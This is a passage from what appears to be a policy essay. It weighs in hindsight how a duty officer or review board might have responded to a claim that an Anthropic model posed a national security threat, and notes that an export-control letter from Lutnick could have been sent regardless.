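This is partly hindsight. A duty officer who heard at 11 p.m. that an investor in Anthropic considered the model a national security threat would have been alarmed too, and might have suspended everything. A board that included former laboratory staff might have made the opposite mistake and believed Anthropic too readily. Officials may also have had intelligence, perhaps about the group linked to China, that justified stronger action than the public evidence does. The duty officer would have needed a security clearance and direct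 contact with the intelligence agencies to learn of it.

Even if the board had made a good decision, Lutnick could have sent the same letter at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, unless Congress had also barred the use of export controls for this purpose.
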